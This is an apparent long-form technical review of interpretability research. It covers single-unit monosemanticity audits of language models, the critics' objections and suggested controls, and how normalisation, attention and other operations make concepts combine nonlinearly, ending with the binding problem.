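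Other apparent mixtures come from poor tools. A unit for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things as well, but it was often responding to contexts in which the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. In another passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a unit he thought was finally an arbitrary mixture, because it fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found that they contained "pr" words too.

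Neither explanation covers incidental polysemanticity, in which random starting weights put two unrelated features on one unit even though other units are idle. A unit's training history could help distinguish these possibilities. Under recursive generalization, each new meaning should branch off from an existing one. Under incidental polysemanticity, two unconnected responses should both strengthen from the start. Cammarata says he has seen the branching pattern wherever he has watched units develop.

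### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent

The essay's most widely repeated figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba language model. Units in many recent language models can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, so the audits assess each sign of a unit's activation, called a "neuron pole", separately. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

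According to thezvi, this result is not directly comparable with the 2023 figure of 1.7 per cent, even though it looks like a fifty-fold improvement. Hindustan Times reports a third result that helps to show why. Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 units have one main meaning.

| | 2023 project | New GPT-2 XL sample | Qwen3-32B audit |
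|---|---|---|---|
| Items judged | 307,200 units | 500 units | Poles of units |
| Standard | Explanation captures over half the variance | One main meaning | One main job, often with related offshoots |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

With 500 units, the sampling error on the 70 per cent figure is only about four percentage points. GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools and a different standard. Only the further rise to 90 per cent could reflect a difference between the two models, and some of that may come from counting poles.

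The change of standard alone could explain a great deal. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on the one token in a hundred that fits its main job, and on all other tokens its activation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1.2. A perfect explanation of the main job would capture only 41 per cent of the variance, so the unit would fail the 2023 test. An auditor who looked mainly at strong activations would say that the unit had one main job. Both verdicts would be correct, because the 2023 test also counts the variation on all the other tokens.

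Counting poles instead of units also makes the later figure more lenient. If the two poles of each unit were independent, a 90 per cent pass rate would mean that both poles passed in only 81 per cent of units, and those two poles could still represent different concepts. A unit that responded positively to dogs and negatively to aeroplanes would count as two successes. Chance collisions of this kind survived in the model of incidental polysemanticity. Treating the poles separately is reasonable when only one of the two concepts is present, because the sign shows which one it is. When both are present, they can cancel, as two features in one dimension do.

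### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning unit too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*.

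Cammarata acknowledges part of Nanda's point in a footnote. The share of units with one job depends on whether one counts weak activations and on what one regards as a single thing. A Donald Trump unit, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and the Titanic unit responds weakly to things such as other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata thinks the exact percentage matters little compared with why things share a unit. He would treat a unit with two or three meanings as having one group of meanings, because he thinks the network treats them as similar.

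A determined observer can find something in common among almost any set of things. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, imagines a unit that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. Italy produces all of these seemingly unrelated things. That connection might explain the unit's responses, or it might be a coincidence that somebody noticed after seeing the list. To tell which, one would need to check whether the unit also responds to Italian products that weren't on the list and ignores tiles and shotguns from elsewhere.

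Researchers also disagree about what makes a unit "monosemantic", or limited to a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several criteria that they use: whether the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role or resists division into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For instance, 4e:55 can be described briefly as "V shape", but a network that relied on it alone to detect cats would misclassify cars as cats.

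### Testing descriptions and effects

Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published in November, addresses some of these objections. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) focus more on what a unit does inside the network than on whether its inputs seem alike. For each unit, they trace which earlier units drive its activation and which later units use its output. They then group these small circuits into "modes", each with its own function. Most units have either one mode or one that matters far more than the rest. One unit for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They also say that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

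They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the essay. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the many separate blocks of units in a layer. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen blocks to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This supports concentrating on strong activations, although the weak ones evidently have some effect.

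AI agents then wrote a description of each unit, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the unit from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also write passages that activated the unit more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. Finally, they replaced a unit's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage caused by switching the unit off, where 100 per cent is the most that any such replacement could undo. A description that merely sounds plausible is much less likely to pass these tests. The 95 per cent result is the least demanding of the three, because random text seldom contains anything close to the unit's subject. Passages that nearly fit the description would be a harder test.

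A unit's output can also be simpler than the range of inputs that activate it. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer reads and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. A unit always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, translated these vectors into words and checked the translations by switching units off or moving their outputs to other layers. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the Gospel of John. In both cases, the vector it added translated to "John". An automatic description of what activated the unit did not mention John.

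Shone and Dunlap found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measure differs from Cammarata's, so it can't confirm his 90 per cent. A unit that fires for both hackers and evangelists is polysemantic judging by its inputs, but much less so judging by its output. Like the unit that responds to both senses of "bank", it may be responding to a word that the two subjects share.

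Several units usually work together to produce a model's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits behind such behaviour in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and found that single units described these circuits as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders did. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because single units seemed to mix too many concepts to be studied, so this result weakens the case for always using one. The result doesn't establish that each unit in a circuit has one meaning.

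The number of units needed depends heavily on the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published anonymously by inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the ablation test on 23 open models and allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of units needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many units in total. The number also rose in the three other families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

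The reply also qualifies the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues found that the model keeps 7.8 per cent of its active units under their procedure, but they had left untouched the shared expert, a block of units that processes every token. With that block included, the figure is about 18 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the units' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the units receive them. These results don't measure what the units mean. inneratom-ai has promised a separate labelling study to test the 90 per cent claim.

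Even a complete set of accurate labels might leave important behaviour unexplained. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers can understand part of what a unit does with no guarantee that they understand all of it. A unit for pointed objects could contribute to something quite different when it fires together with another unit. *Media Monitor* also cites an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the leading models. This is compatible with the 90 per cent figure, because knowing each unit's main function is a small part of knowing how a network computes.

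### Random directions and random networks

An audit of units needs a control, because even a randomly chosen direction in activation space can seem to have a meaning. The inputs in any collection form clusters, such as sports photographs or legal documents, and the inputs that score highest along an arbitrary direction will often come from the same cluster. The apparent meaning may then change with the collection. Shone and Dunlap list this among the reasons researchers moved away from single units, citing a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which explanations changed with the dataset.

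For a claim about units in particular, the natural control is to have the same auditors also judge random directions from the same layer, without telling them which are units and which are random directions. If 90 per cent of the random directions also seemed to have one main function, the result would reflect the auditors or the data more than the units. If far fewer did, that would be good evidence that training had aligned features with the unit axes. A similar check would be useful for the V shape, mixing images from unrelated units into a single grid and counting how often people found a convincing common theme.

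As another control, researchers have fitted sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. They found that the usual summary scores often fail to show whether an autoencoder has picked up learned computation. Some features from trained models clearly do come from learning, but a good average score isn't enough to establish that. This may be because the text already has many sparse features in overlapping combinations, which a random network largely preserves, or because random weights create this kind of structure. Either way, the result weakens the case for using high interpretability scores as proof that a network has learned to pack features by superposition. The same caution applies to audits of single units, where comparison with a random network would show how much of the apparent order comes from the text.

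### Why clean units can still share a crowded stream

If future audits pass all these tests and show that nearly every unit has one meaning, that would be strong evidence against superposition within the layers that contain those units, since superposition implies polysemantic units. An audit that ignores weak activations would leave some doubt, because weak activations could carry extra features.

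The residual stream is a separate, much narrower space. In GPT-2 XL it has 1,600 dimensions, and 307,200 units (6,400 per layer) write to it. Most of their output vectors must therefore overlap with others, even if each unit encodes only one concept. Many units may add the same feature, so the number of units is not the number of features. The stream is in superposition if it carries more than 1,600 distinct features that later layers can still read.

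The pentagon from the toy models shows how this can happen without any mixed units. Five units each respond to one feature and write to a stream of two dimensions, along directions 72 degrees apart. Five later units each read one of these directions and fire when the reading exceeds 0.5. If only one feature is active at a time, the later unit for that feature reads 1 and the others read at most 0.31, so only the correct unit fires. An audit would therefore find that each of the ten units responds to exactly one feature.

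If features 1 and 3 are active together, their readings drop to 0.19 and neither of their later units fires. The reading for feature 2 is 0.62, so its unit fires even though feature 2 is absent. The error arises in the stream between the two sets of units, and only when two features are active at once. An audit that collects the strongest examples for each unit, or tests one concept at a time, would be unlikely to find it.

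## Which network operations make combination nonlinear

In the pentagon example, inputs combine additively except at the later units, which compare their readings with a threshold. Most networks use a few standard operations, each with its own effect on two inputs that arrive together.

### Linear maps and biases

A linear map multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$. If two concepts produce the vectors $a$ and $b$, then $W(a+b) = Wa + Wb$, so the response to the pair is the sum of the responses to each concept alone. Convolutions, which apply one small set of weights at every position in an image, are also linear.

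Most layers add a bias as well, and this can make an additive unit look sublinear. Suppose a unit has a bias of 0.5, and A contributes 1.0 and B 0.7. Its activation is 1.5 for A alone, 1.2 for B alone and 2.2 for both. The two separate activations add up to 2.7, which is 0.5 more than the activation for both, because their sum counts the bias twice. Subtracting the activation for an empty input from every measurement removes the discrepancy.

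Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* that batch normalisation, common in vision networks, uses fixed statistics after training. It therefore only rescales and shifts each unit by a constant amount, and does not make units compete.

### Thresholds, gates and saturation

A ReLU with a threshold of 1 outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1. Two inputs of 0.8 each produce an output of zero separately, but together they sum to 1.6 and produce an output of 0.6. This combination is superadditive, and it makes the unit a detector for the conjunction. A negative second input makes the combination subadditive. If A contributes 1.5 and B contributes −0.4, the output is 0.5 for A alone, zero for B alone and 0.1 for both. B suppresses the response to A, although a test with B alone would suggest that B has no effect on the unit.

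Superadditivity requires a positive threshold. With a threshold of zero, two positive inputs add exactly and two inputs of opposite sign partly cancel, so the response to a pair never exceeds the sum of the separate responses. The negative biases that let Elhage and colleagues' toy models discard small interference create a positive threshold, so they also make superadditive responses possible.

In a transformer, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the wide row of units. Many recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each unit computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. If concept A supplies only one factor and concept B only the other, the unit outputs zero when just one concept is present and the product of the two factors when both are.

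Saturating functions level off, so they compress large inputs. The function tanh turns an input of 1 into 0.76 and an input of 2 into 0.96, far below the 1.52 that two separate inputs of 1 would give in total. Inputs of 0.1 still add almost perfectly. An S-shaped function such as the logistic sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, can also be superadditive at low inputs. At a resting input of −4, the output is 0.02. Adding 2 to the input raises the output to 0.12, and adding a second 2 raises it to 0.50.

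### How nonlinear trained MLPs are

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) notes that an MLP without its activation function would be one linear map plus a bias. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) measured how close trained MLPs come to being linear. He recorded each MLP's inputs and outputs on Wikipedia text, computed the best linear map between them and checked how much of the variance it explained on held-out text.

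In the smallest GPT-2, the share of variance explained by the linear map ranged from 99.6 per cent in the third of twelve layers to 22 per cent in the ninth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function, but in its second layer the linear map explained only 45 per cent of the variance, compared with 95 per cent in GPT-2. Replacing the second-layer MLP with its linear map raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting the next token, by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia. A model's activation function is therefore a weak predictor of how additive its layers are.

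Whipp also tested whether products of two inputs could explain what the linear map missed. Adding 16 such products usually explained less than one additional percentage point of the variance, and never more than 13 points. Pairwise multiplication is therefore a poor general description of how these MLPs depart from addition, even in the model with explicit gates.

The scores give more weight to outputs that vary a lot. In GPT-2's second layer, one output coordinate has about 100 times the variance of a typical one, so the score could be high even if the other coordinates behave nonlinearly. The scores also leave out the effect of normalisation, because the MLPs receive vectors that are already normalised.

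### Pooling

Vision networks often compute the same unit at many positions in an image and then pool the results into one number. Max pooling keeps the largest. If a unit has an activation of 1.0 on a dog at the left and 0.2 on a car at the right, the pooled value is 1.0, the same as it would be without the car.

Average pooling is linear, but an object's contribution to the pooled value depends on how much of the image it covers. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1.0 at positions showing a dog, 0.2 at positions showing a car and zero on the background, and the image has 100 positions. A dog covering 40 positions gives a pooled value of 0.40, and a car of the same size gives 0.08. If both appear together at that size, the value is 0.48, the exact sum. If the experimenter shrinks each to 20 positions to fit both in, the value is 0.24, the exact mean. An additive network can therefore appear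 to average because the objects are smaller in the combined image.

### RMSNorm and layer normalisation

Normalisation makes even concepts at right angles to each other compete. Most recent open language models, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, use RMSNorm, while standard vision transformers use layer normalisation (*Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) gives a survey). RMSNorm divides an activation vector $h$ with $m$ entries by their root mean square, so that every vector comes out with the same length:

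$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{m}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} .$$

Models usually then multiply each entry by a learned constant, which is a linear step.

Suppose that $k$ features are active at strength 1 along perpendicular unit vectors. By Pythagoras' theorem, their sum has length $\sqrt{k}$. Normalisation rescales this sum to length $\sqrt{m}$, so each feature has a reading of $\sqrt{m}/\sqrt{k}$, compared with $\sqrt{m}$ when it is alone. Each feature therefore keeps $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its size. With two features, each keeps 0.71 of its size, whereas addition would keep all of it and averaging would keep half. With four features, each keeps 0.5.

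When the strengths differ, the weaker feature loses more. The table gives each reading as a fraction of the reading any feature gives alone.

| Strength of A | Strength of B | Reading of A | Reading of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Normalisation removes the vector's length, so B alone would give a reading of 1.00 at a strength of 0.2 or 3. In the second row, A is barely affected and B is at a fifth of its usual size, so the pair looks almost like winner-take-all. The derivative in *Chaos in reason* (2026) explains why A changes so little. RMSNorm cancels the part of a small change that lies along the existing vector and divides the rest by the vector's root mean square, so a weak addition at right angles mostly turns the vector slightly.

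When two features are equally strong, the reading of each after normalisation is the cosine of half the angle between their directions. In the pentagon, neighbouring features raise each other's reading to 1.31 before normalisation, but the reading afterwards is 0.81. For features two steps apart, normalisation raises the reading from 0.19 to 0.31. After normalisation, no reading can exceed the value for a feature alone, even when interference is positive.

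The factor of 0.71 also applies only when nothing else is active. If 50 equal features at right angles are already present, adding a 51st reduces each by only 1 per cent, since $\sqrt{50/51} = 0.99$. Adding a concept to a sentence that already expresses many should therefore reduce the others much less than adding it to an almost empty input.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing by their standard deviation. The subtraction is linear, so the competition again comes from the division. If the feature directions have a mean of zero, the result is the same $1/\sqrt{k}$. If instead each feature has its own unit, and $k$ of the $m$ units are at 1 and the rest at 0, the mean is $k/m$ and the variance is $(k/m)(1-k/m)$. An active unit comes out at $\sqrt{(m-k)/k}$, which is

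$$\sqrt{\frac{m-k}{k(m-1)}}$$

of its value when it is the only active one. For two features in the smallest GPT-2, with 768 dimensions, this is 0.71 again. In a two-unit layer, the result is much worse. A dog alone turns (1, 0) into (1, −1), and a car alone turns (0, 1) into (−1, 1). With both present, (1, 1) has no variance left after the subtraction, and the output is (0, 0).

### Undoing the rescaling, and using it

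RMSNorm shrinks all the features in a vector by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. This doesn't change the result of a later unit that compares A with B, but it can change the result of one that compares A with a fixed threshold. For example, a unit with a threshold of 0.8 on the table's scale fires when A is present alone, at 1.00, but not when an equally strong B is also present, which reduces A to 0.71. The unit therefore detects "A without B", even though it has no connection to B.

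One remedy is to keep a constant entry in the vector. Normalisation shrinks the constant along with everything else, so a unit that uses it as its threshold makes the right decision however many features are active. A large constant can also prevent most of the shrinkage. If the constant is $M$ and the rest of the vector is $z$, Ni and colleagues show that, after a fixed rescaling, normalisation multiplies $z$ by

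$$\left(1 + \frac{\lVert z \rVert^2}{M^2}\right)^{-1/2} .$$

With $M = 10$, a single feature of strength 1 keeps 0.995 of its size and two such features keep 0.990 each, so the combination is almost additive. Later weights discard the constant and scale the features back up. Ni and colleagues prove that one extra unit is enough for a small network with RMSNorm to approximate any given network of the same kind without it, provided the activation function is suitable. They also prove that layer normalisation needs two extra units. These results show that such weights exist, but not whether training finds them.

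Networks can also use the rescaling in layer normalisation to compute nonlinear functions. *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation* (2025) proves that linear maps combined with layer normalisation, applied separately to groups of units, can approximate any continuous function without any other nonlinearity.

### An additive stream with non-additive readouts

*Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes a language model's scores for the next token as

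$$\text{scores} = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) = \sum_i W_{\text{out}}\,(s \odot z_i) ,$$

where $z_i$ are the vectors that the separate parts of the model, such as its attention parts and MLPs, add to the residual stream, and $s$ holds the scaling factors that normalisation applies to each entry. For a given input, the scores are a sum of separate contributions. But $s$ depends on all the parts together, so changing one of them rescales the contributions of the rest. The attention parts and MLPs in earlier layers also read the stream through a normalisation step, so the same applies to them.

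Researchers often estimate the direct effect of an attention head, one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer, on the scores by treating LayerNorm's scale as fixed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared this estimate with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final stream. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the two differed on average by 49 per cent of the typical effect, with a confidence interval of 30 to 66 per cent.

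Researchers removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 by replacing the standard deviation with a fixed average in one place at a time, retraining the model a little after each replacement. The error in estimating each component's direct effect on the output then fell to zero, as it must when the final readout is linear. Loss on a filtered test collection rose by only 0.03 to 0.10 across the four sizes of GPT-2, although the largest model became extremely overconfident on a few unusual sequences outside that collection. Normalisation therefore makes contributions to the output substantially non-additive, but GPT-2 can do nearly as well without it. Other approximations that assume linearity did not become more accurate, which suggests that attention and the MLPs are also sources of nonlinearity.

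A few units in the last MLP of GPT-2, called confidence neurons, do use the normalisation scale. They have large output weights but change every token's score by nearly the same amount, so they barely affect the predicted probabilities directly. They lengthen the residual stream vector, so normalisation shrinks its other components and the prediction becomes less confident. When Baroni and colleagues fixed the activations of three such units at their averages, the loss changed in the original GPT-2 Medium but not in the version without normalisation.

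A layer may also partly reverse what the previous layer added to the stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this in five of seven families of language models. The average cosine between the contributions of adjacent layers was about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine near zero. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. Layers cancelled many of the strongest components of the previous layer's contribution almost completely, but reinforced others by about half. The experiment scaled whole layer outputs, so it doesn't show what happens to a single concept, but two concepts that add in one layer's output could well stop adding one layer later.

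### Softmax attention

An attention head gives each position in the text a score $e_i$, turns the scores into weights and outputs the weighted sum of vectors $v_i$ read from the positions:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i/\theta)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/\theta)} , \qquad y = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i .$$

The temperature $\theta$ is usually 1. If $k$ positions have the same score $e$ and the other scores are negligible, each of the $k$ positions gets $\exp(e/\theta)/\big(k \exp(e/\theta)\big) = 1/k$ of the weight. This averages the concepts at those positions exactly, so each concept arrives at half size when there are two such positions and at a tenth when there are ten.

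When an attention head has two positions whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the higher-scoring position gets a weight of $\alpha_1 = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ at a temperature of 1. This is 0.5 for a difference of 0, 0.73 for 1, 0.88 for 2 and 0.993 for 5. The output is $\alpha_1 v_1 + (1-\alpha_1) v_2$, the same form as Bao and Tsao's formula for a cell that sees a face and an object. The head can therefore do anything from averaging to winner-take-all, but it cannot add the two values. A layer can still add them by using one head for each position, because it sums the heads' outputs.

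Winner-take-all is harder to reach in long texts. For one position to get half of a head's weight when the other $n-1$ positions have equal scores, its score must exceed theirs by $\ln(n-1)$, or 8.3 for 4,000 tokens. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every weight must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as the text grows. When the paper tested Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.69, which allows a single position at most about 7 per cent of the weight. The widest gap was 14.78, which allows over 99 per cent, so winner-take-all is still possible for some heads at this length.

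Lowering the temperature concentrates attention on the positions with the highest scores. In tests based on the card game SET, *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports that multiplying the scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised accuracy to 83.1, 98.7 and 99.7 per cent, and that choosing only the top position gave 99.8 per cent. But when only the top position counts, a small error in the scores can select the wrong one. In a different task, with sets of 4,096 items, this method was right only 36.3 per cent of the time. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies a compromise called α-entmax, which still averages the positions it keeps but can give exactly $1/k$ to each of the top $k$ and nothing to the rest, however long the text.

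The effects of normalisation and attention can compound. Suppose an attention head responds to feature A and gives a token with only A a score of 4. If another token has both A and an equally strong B, normalisation scales its A component to 0.71 of its original value, so its score is 2.83 if B contributes nothing. If those are the only two tokens, the one with A alone gets 76 per cent of the attention weight, about three times as much as the other.

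### Vision networks with built-in divisive normalisation

Softmax divides each position's exponentiated score by the total. Divisive normalisation does something similar to the activations of units. Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024), in *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, use the form

$$y_i = \frac{z_i}{\beta_i + \sum_j \gamma_{ij} |z_j|} ,$$

where $z_i$ is a unit's input and training sets the constants $\beta$ and the weights $\gamma$. The biological version, which Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, set out, also raises the terms to a power.

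If two units have inputs of 1 and every $\gamma$ is 1, each unit's activation is $(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)$ of what it would be if that unit were active alone. This fraction is 0.5 when $\beta$ is 0, 0.67 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.92 when $\beta$ is 10. Training can therefore make a layer do anything from averaging its inputs to nearly adding them. With RMSNorm, the fraction stays at 0.71 because RMSNorm pools squares and takes a square root.

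Hernández-Cámara and colleagues put four such layers into a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image, and trained it on street scenes. The layers increased the number of parameters by 1.8 per cent. When they varied the activity around a central pixel, its response fell as its neighbours became more active. This effect was stronger in deeper layers because training had lowered $\beta$ relative to $\gamma$ there. The table gives accuracy as the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect, averaged over ten training runs.

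| Test images | Trained on clear scenes: without | with | Trained on clear and foggy scenes: without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Heavy fog | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Night | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Divisive normalisation helps most on conditions that are missing from the training data. Adding foggy scenes to the training data improves performance in fog far more than normalisation does, and once they are added, normalisation adds little.

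Results for image classification are similarly modest. Miller, Chung and Miller (*Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet*) made neighbouring features inhibit one another in all five of AlexNet's convolutional layers. Accuracy on two standard image collections generally rose by one or two percentage points in networks with batch normalisation, group normalisation or neither. They don't report as consistent a gain for networks with layer normalisation. Veerabadran (2021, *Bio-Inspired Learnable Divisive Normalization for ANNs*) also found higher accuracy, and faster learning from limited data, in a nine-layer network.

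Cirincione, Verrier and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, added divisive normalisation only to an early stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. The network kept 99 per cent of its accuracy on clean images and became 18 per cent more robust, in relative terms, to corruptions such as noise and blur. An earlier comparison, *Normalizing the Normalizers* (2016), found divisive normalisation about as good as batch normalisation in convolutional networks and better in recurrent ones. These accuracy figures support using competition between units to cope with changes in lighting and contrast, but they don't measure how the trained networks respond to two objects at once.

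## Combinations with a meaning of their own

A layer could represent every active concept without interference and still lose information about how the concepts go together. A sum of separate feature directions cannot express this information, so the network must combine the features nonlinearly.

### Which colour belongs to which shape

Suppose a layer has four feature directions at right angles, for red, blue, circle and square. A red circle beside a blue square and a blue circle beside a red square both give the same vector, the sum of all four directions, so no decoder can tell the two pictures apart. Working out which features belong to the same object is called the binding problem. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) traces a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt's work in 1961 and uses an older name for the ambiguity, the "superposition catastrophe", in which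 "superposition" just means adding patterns together. Making the layer wider would not help, because it already has a dimension for each feature and the features do not overlap.

Multiplying vectors can preserve which colour belongs to which shape. Suppose one picture contains a red circle and a blue square, and another contains a blue circle and a red square. Let red and circle both have the vector (1, 1), and blue and square both have (1, −1). Colours and shapes are in separate lists, so sharing vectors causes no confusion. Adding all four vectors gives (4, 0) for both pictures. If each object instead contributes the entry-by-entry product of its colour and shape vectors, the first picture gives (1, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 2), while the second gives (1, −1) + (1, −1) = (2, −2).

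Vector symbolic architectures, a family of methods for representing structured information in long vectors, use a "binding" operation of this kind. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) describes the superposition catastrophe as one of the problems that led to it. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* describes some of binding's drawbacks. A product of vectors, unlike a sum, doesn't resemble its parts, so a simple readout for "red" can't detect red in the product for a red circle. Products can also be ambiguous. Little × star plus red × star equals (little + red) × star, so a little star and a red star give the same vector as one little red star. Multiplying each object's features by a label unique to that object removes this ambiguity.

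### Four codes for coloured shapes

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares several ways to represent coloured shapes with units that are either on or off, using examples from Simon Thorpe's 1989 work. The table applies these methods to four colours and four shapes.

| Code | What turns on for a green square | Units needed | What two objects at once leave readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One unit for green squares | 16 | Both objects |
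| Compositional | One unit for green, one for square | 8 | The colours and shapes, but not their pairing |
| Dense | An arbitrary pattern across all units | 4 | Generally neither object |
| Mixed | Two units for green, two for square | Fewer than 8 | Sometimes not even the colours |

The local code is wasteful but flexible. It lets a later unit respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. No unit that applies a threshold to a weighted sum can do this with the compositional code. The sums for a black circle and a white triangle would both have to be above the threshold, and the sums for a black triangle and a white circle both below it. This is impossible because the two pairs of sums have the same total, since each pair uses the weights for black, white, circle and triangle once.

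The compositional code generalises better. What a network learns about red circles through the "red" unit also applies to red squares, and combinations that never occurred in training already have a representation. With a local code, the network has to learn each combination separately. A dense code uses the fewest units, but neighbouring patterns can represent unrelated objects, and a linear readout cannot pick out most colours or shapes.

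Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same patterns. Ten on-off units have 1,024 patterns, enough for ten features that combine freely or for 1,024 items that never occur together. If exactly two features are active at a time, this count allows 45 features, because they form 990 pairs. Sparsity makes the mixed code possible in the same way. The mixed code keeps colour and shape as separate features but lets colours overlap with other colours and shapes with other shapes.

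These codes also show a weakness of linear probes. A probe can detect "red" in the local code by adding up the units for all the red objects, even though the code has no separate feature for red.

### How much pairing vision models keep

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured binding in DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer. The model divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each patch, plus a summary vector for the whole image. Each test image contained 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes. The researchers trained decoders to identify which shapes were present and calculated how much of the initial 39.9 bits of uncertainty each decoder removed.

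Using the summary vector, a linear decoder removed 14.3 per cent, a quadratic decoder 44.9 per cent and a deep network 48.5 per cent. Much of the linear decoder's success came from detecting which colours and shapes were present, regardless of how they were paired. After a correction for this, the linear decoder removed only 0.8 per cent and the quadratic decoder 37.9 per cent. The summary vector therefore contains information about pairing, but mostly in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

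The patch vectors kept far more information. A decoder that first chose which patches to attend to removed 92.2 per cent of the uncertainty. Much of this is due to position, since the red and the circle are in the same place. Huang and colleagues caution that their decoders measure what information can be recovered, which may be more than the model uses.

### Computing conjunctions with shared units

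A ReLU unit with a positive threshold can detect a conjunction, for example by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1)$ when A and B are each 0 or 1. With one such unit per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 units. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to share units among the pairs when few features are active at once.

In one construction, each unit takes input from a random subset of the features, with weight 1 for each feature and a bias of −1, so it fires whenever at least two features in its subset are active. To read out "A and B", a decoder averages the units that receive both. Suppose there are 10,000 units, and each feature feeds each unit with probability 0.1. About 100 units then receive both A and B. Around ten of those also receive a third feature, C, and about one receives both C and a fourth feature, D.

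| Active features | Activations of the 100 units | Reading of "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| A | All at 0 | 0 |
| A and B | All at 1 | 1.00 |
| A, B and C | 90 at 1, 10 at 2 | 1.10 |
| A and C | 10 at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.10 |
| C and D | One at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.01 |

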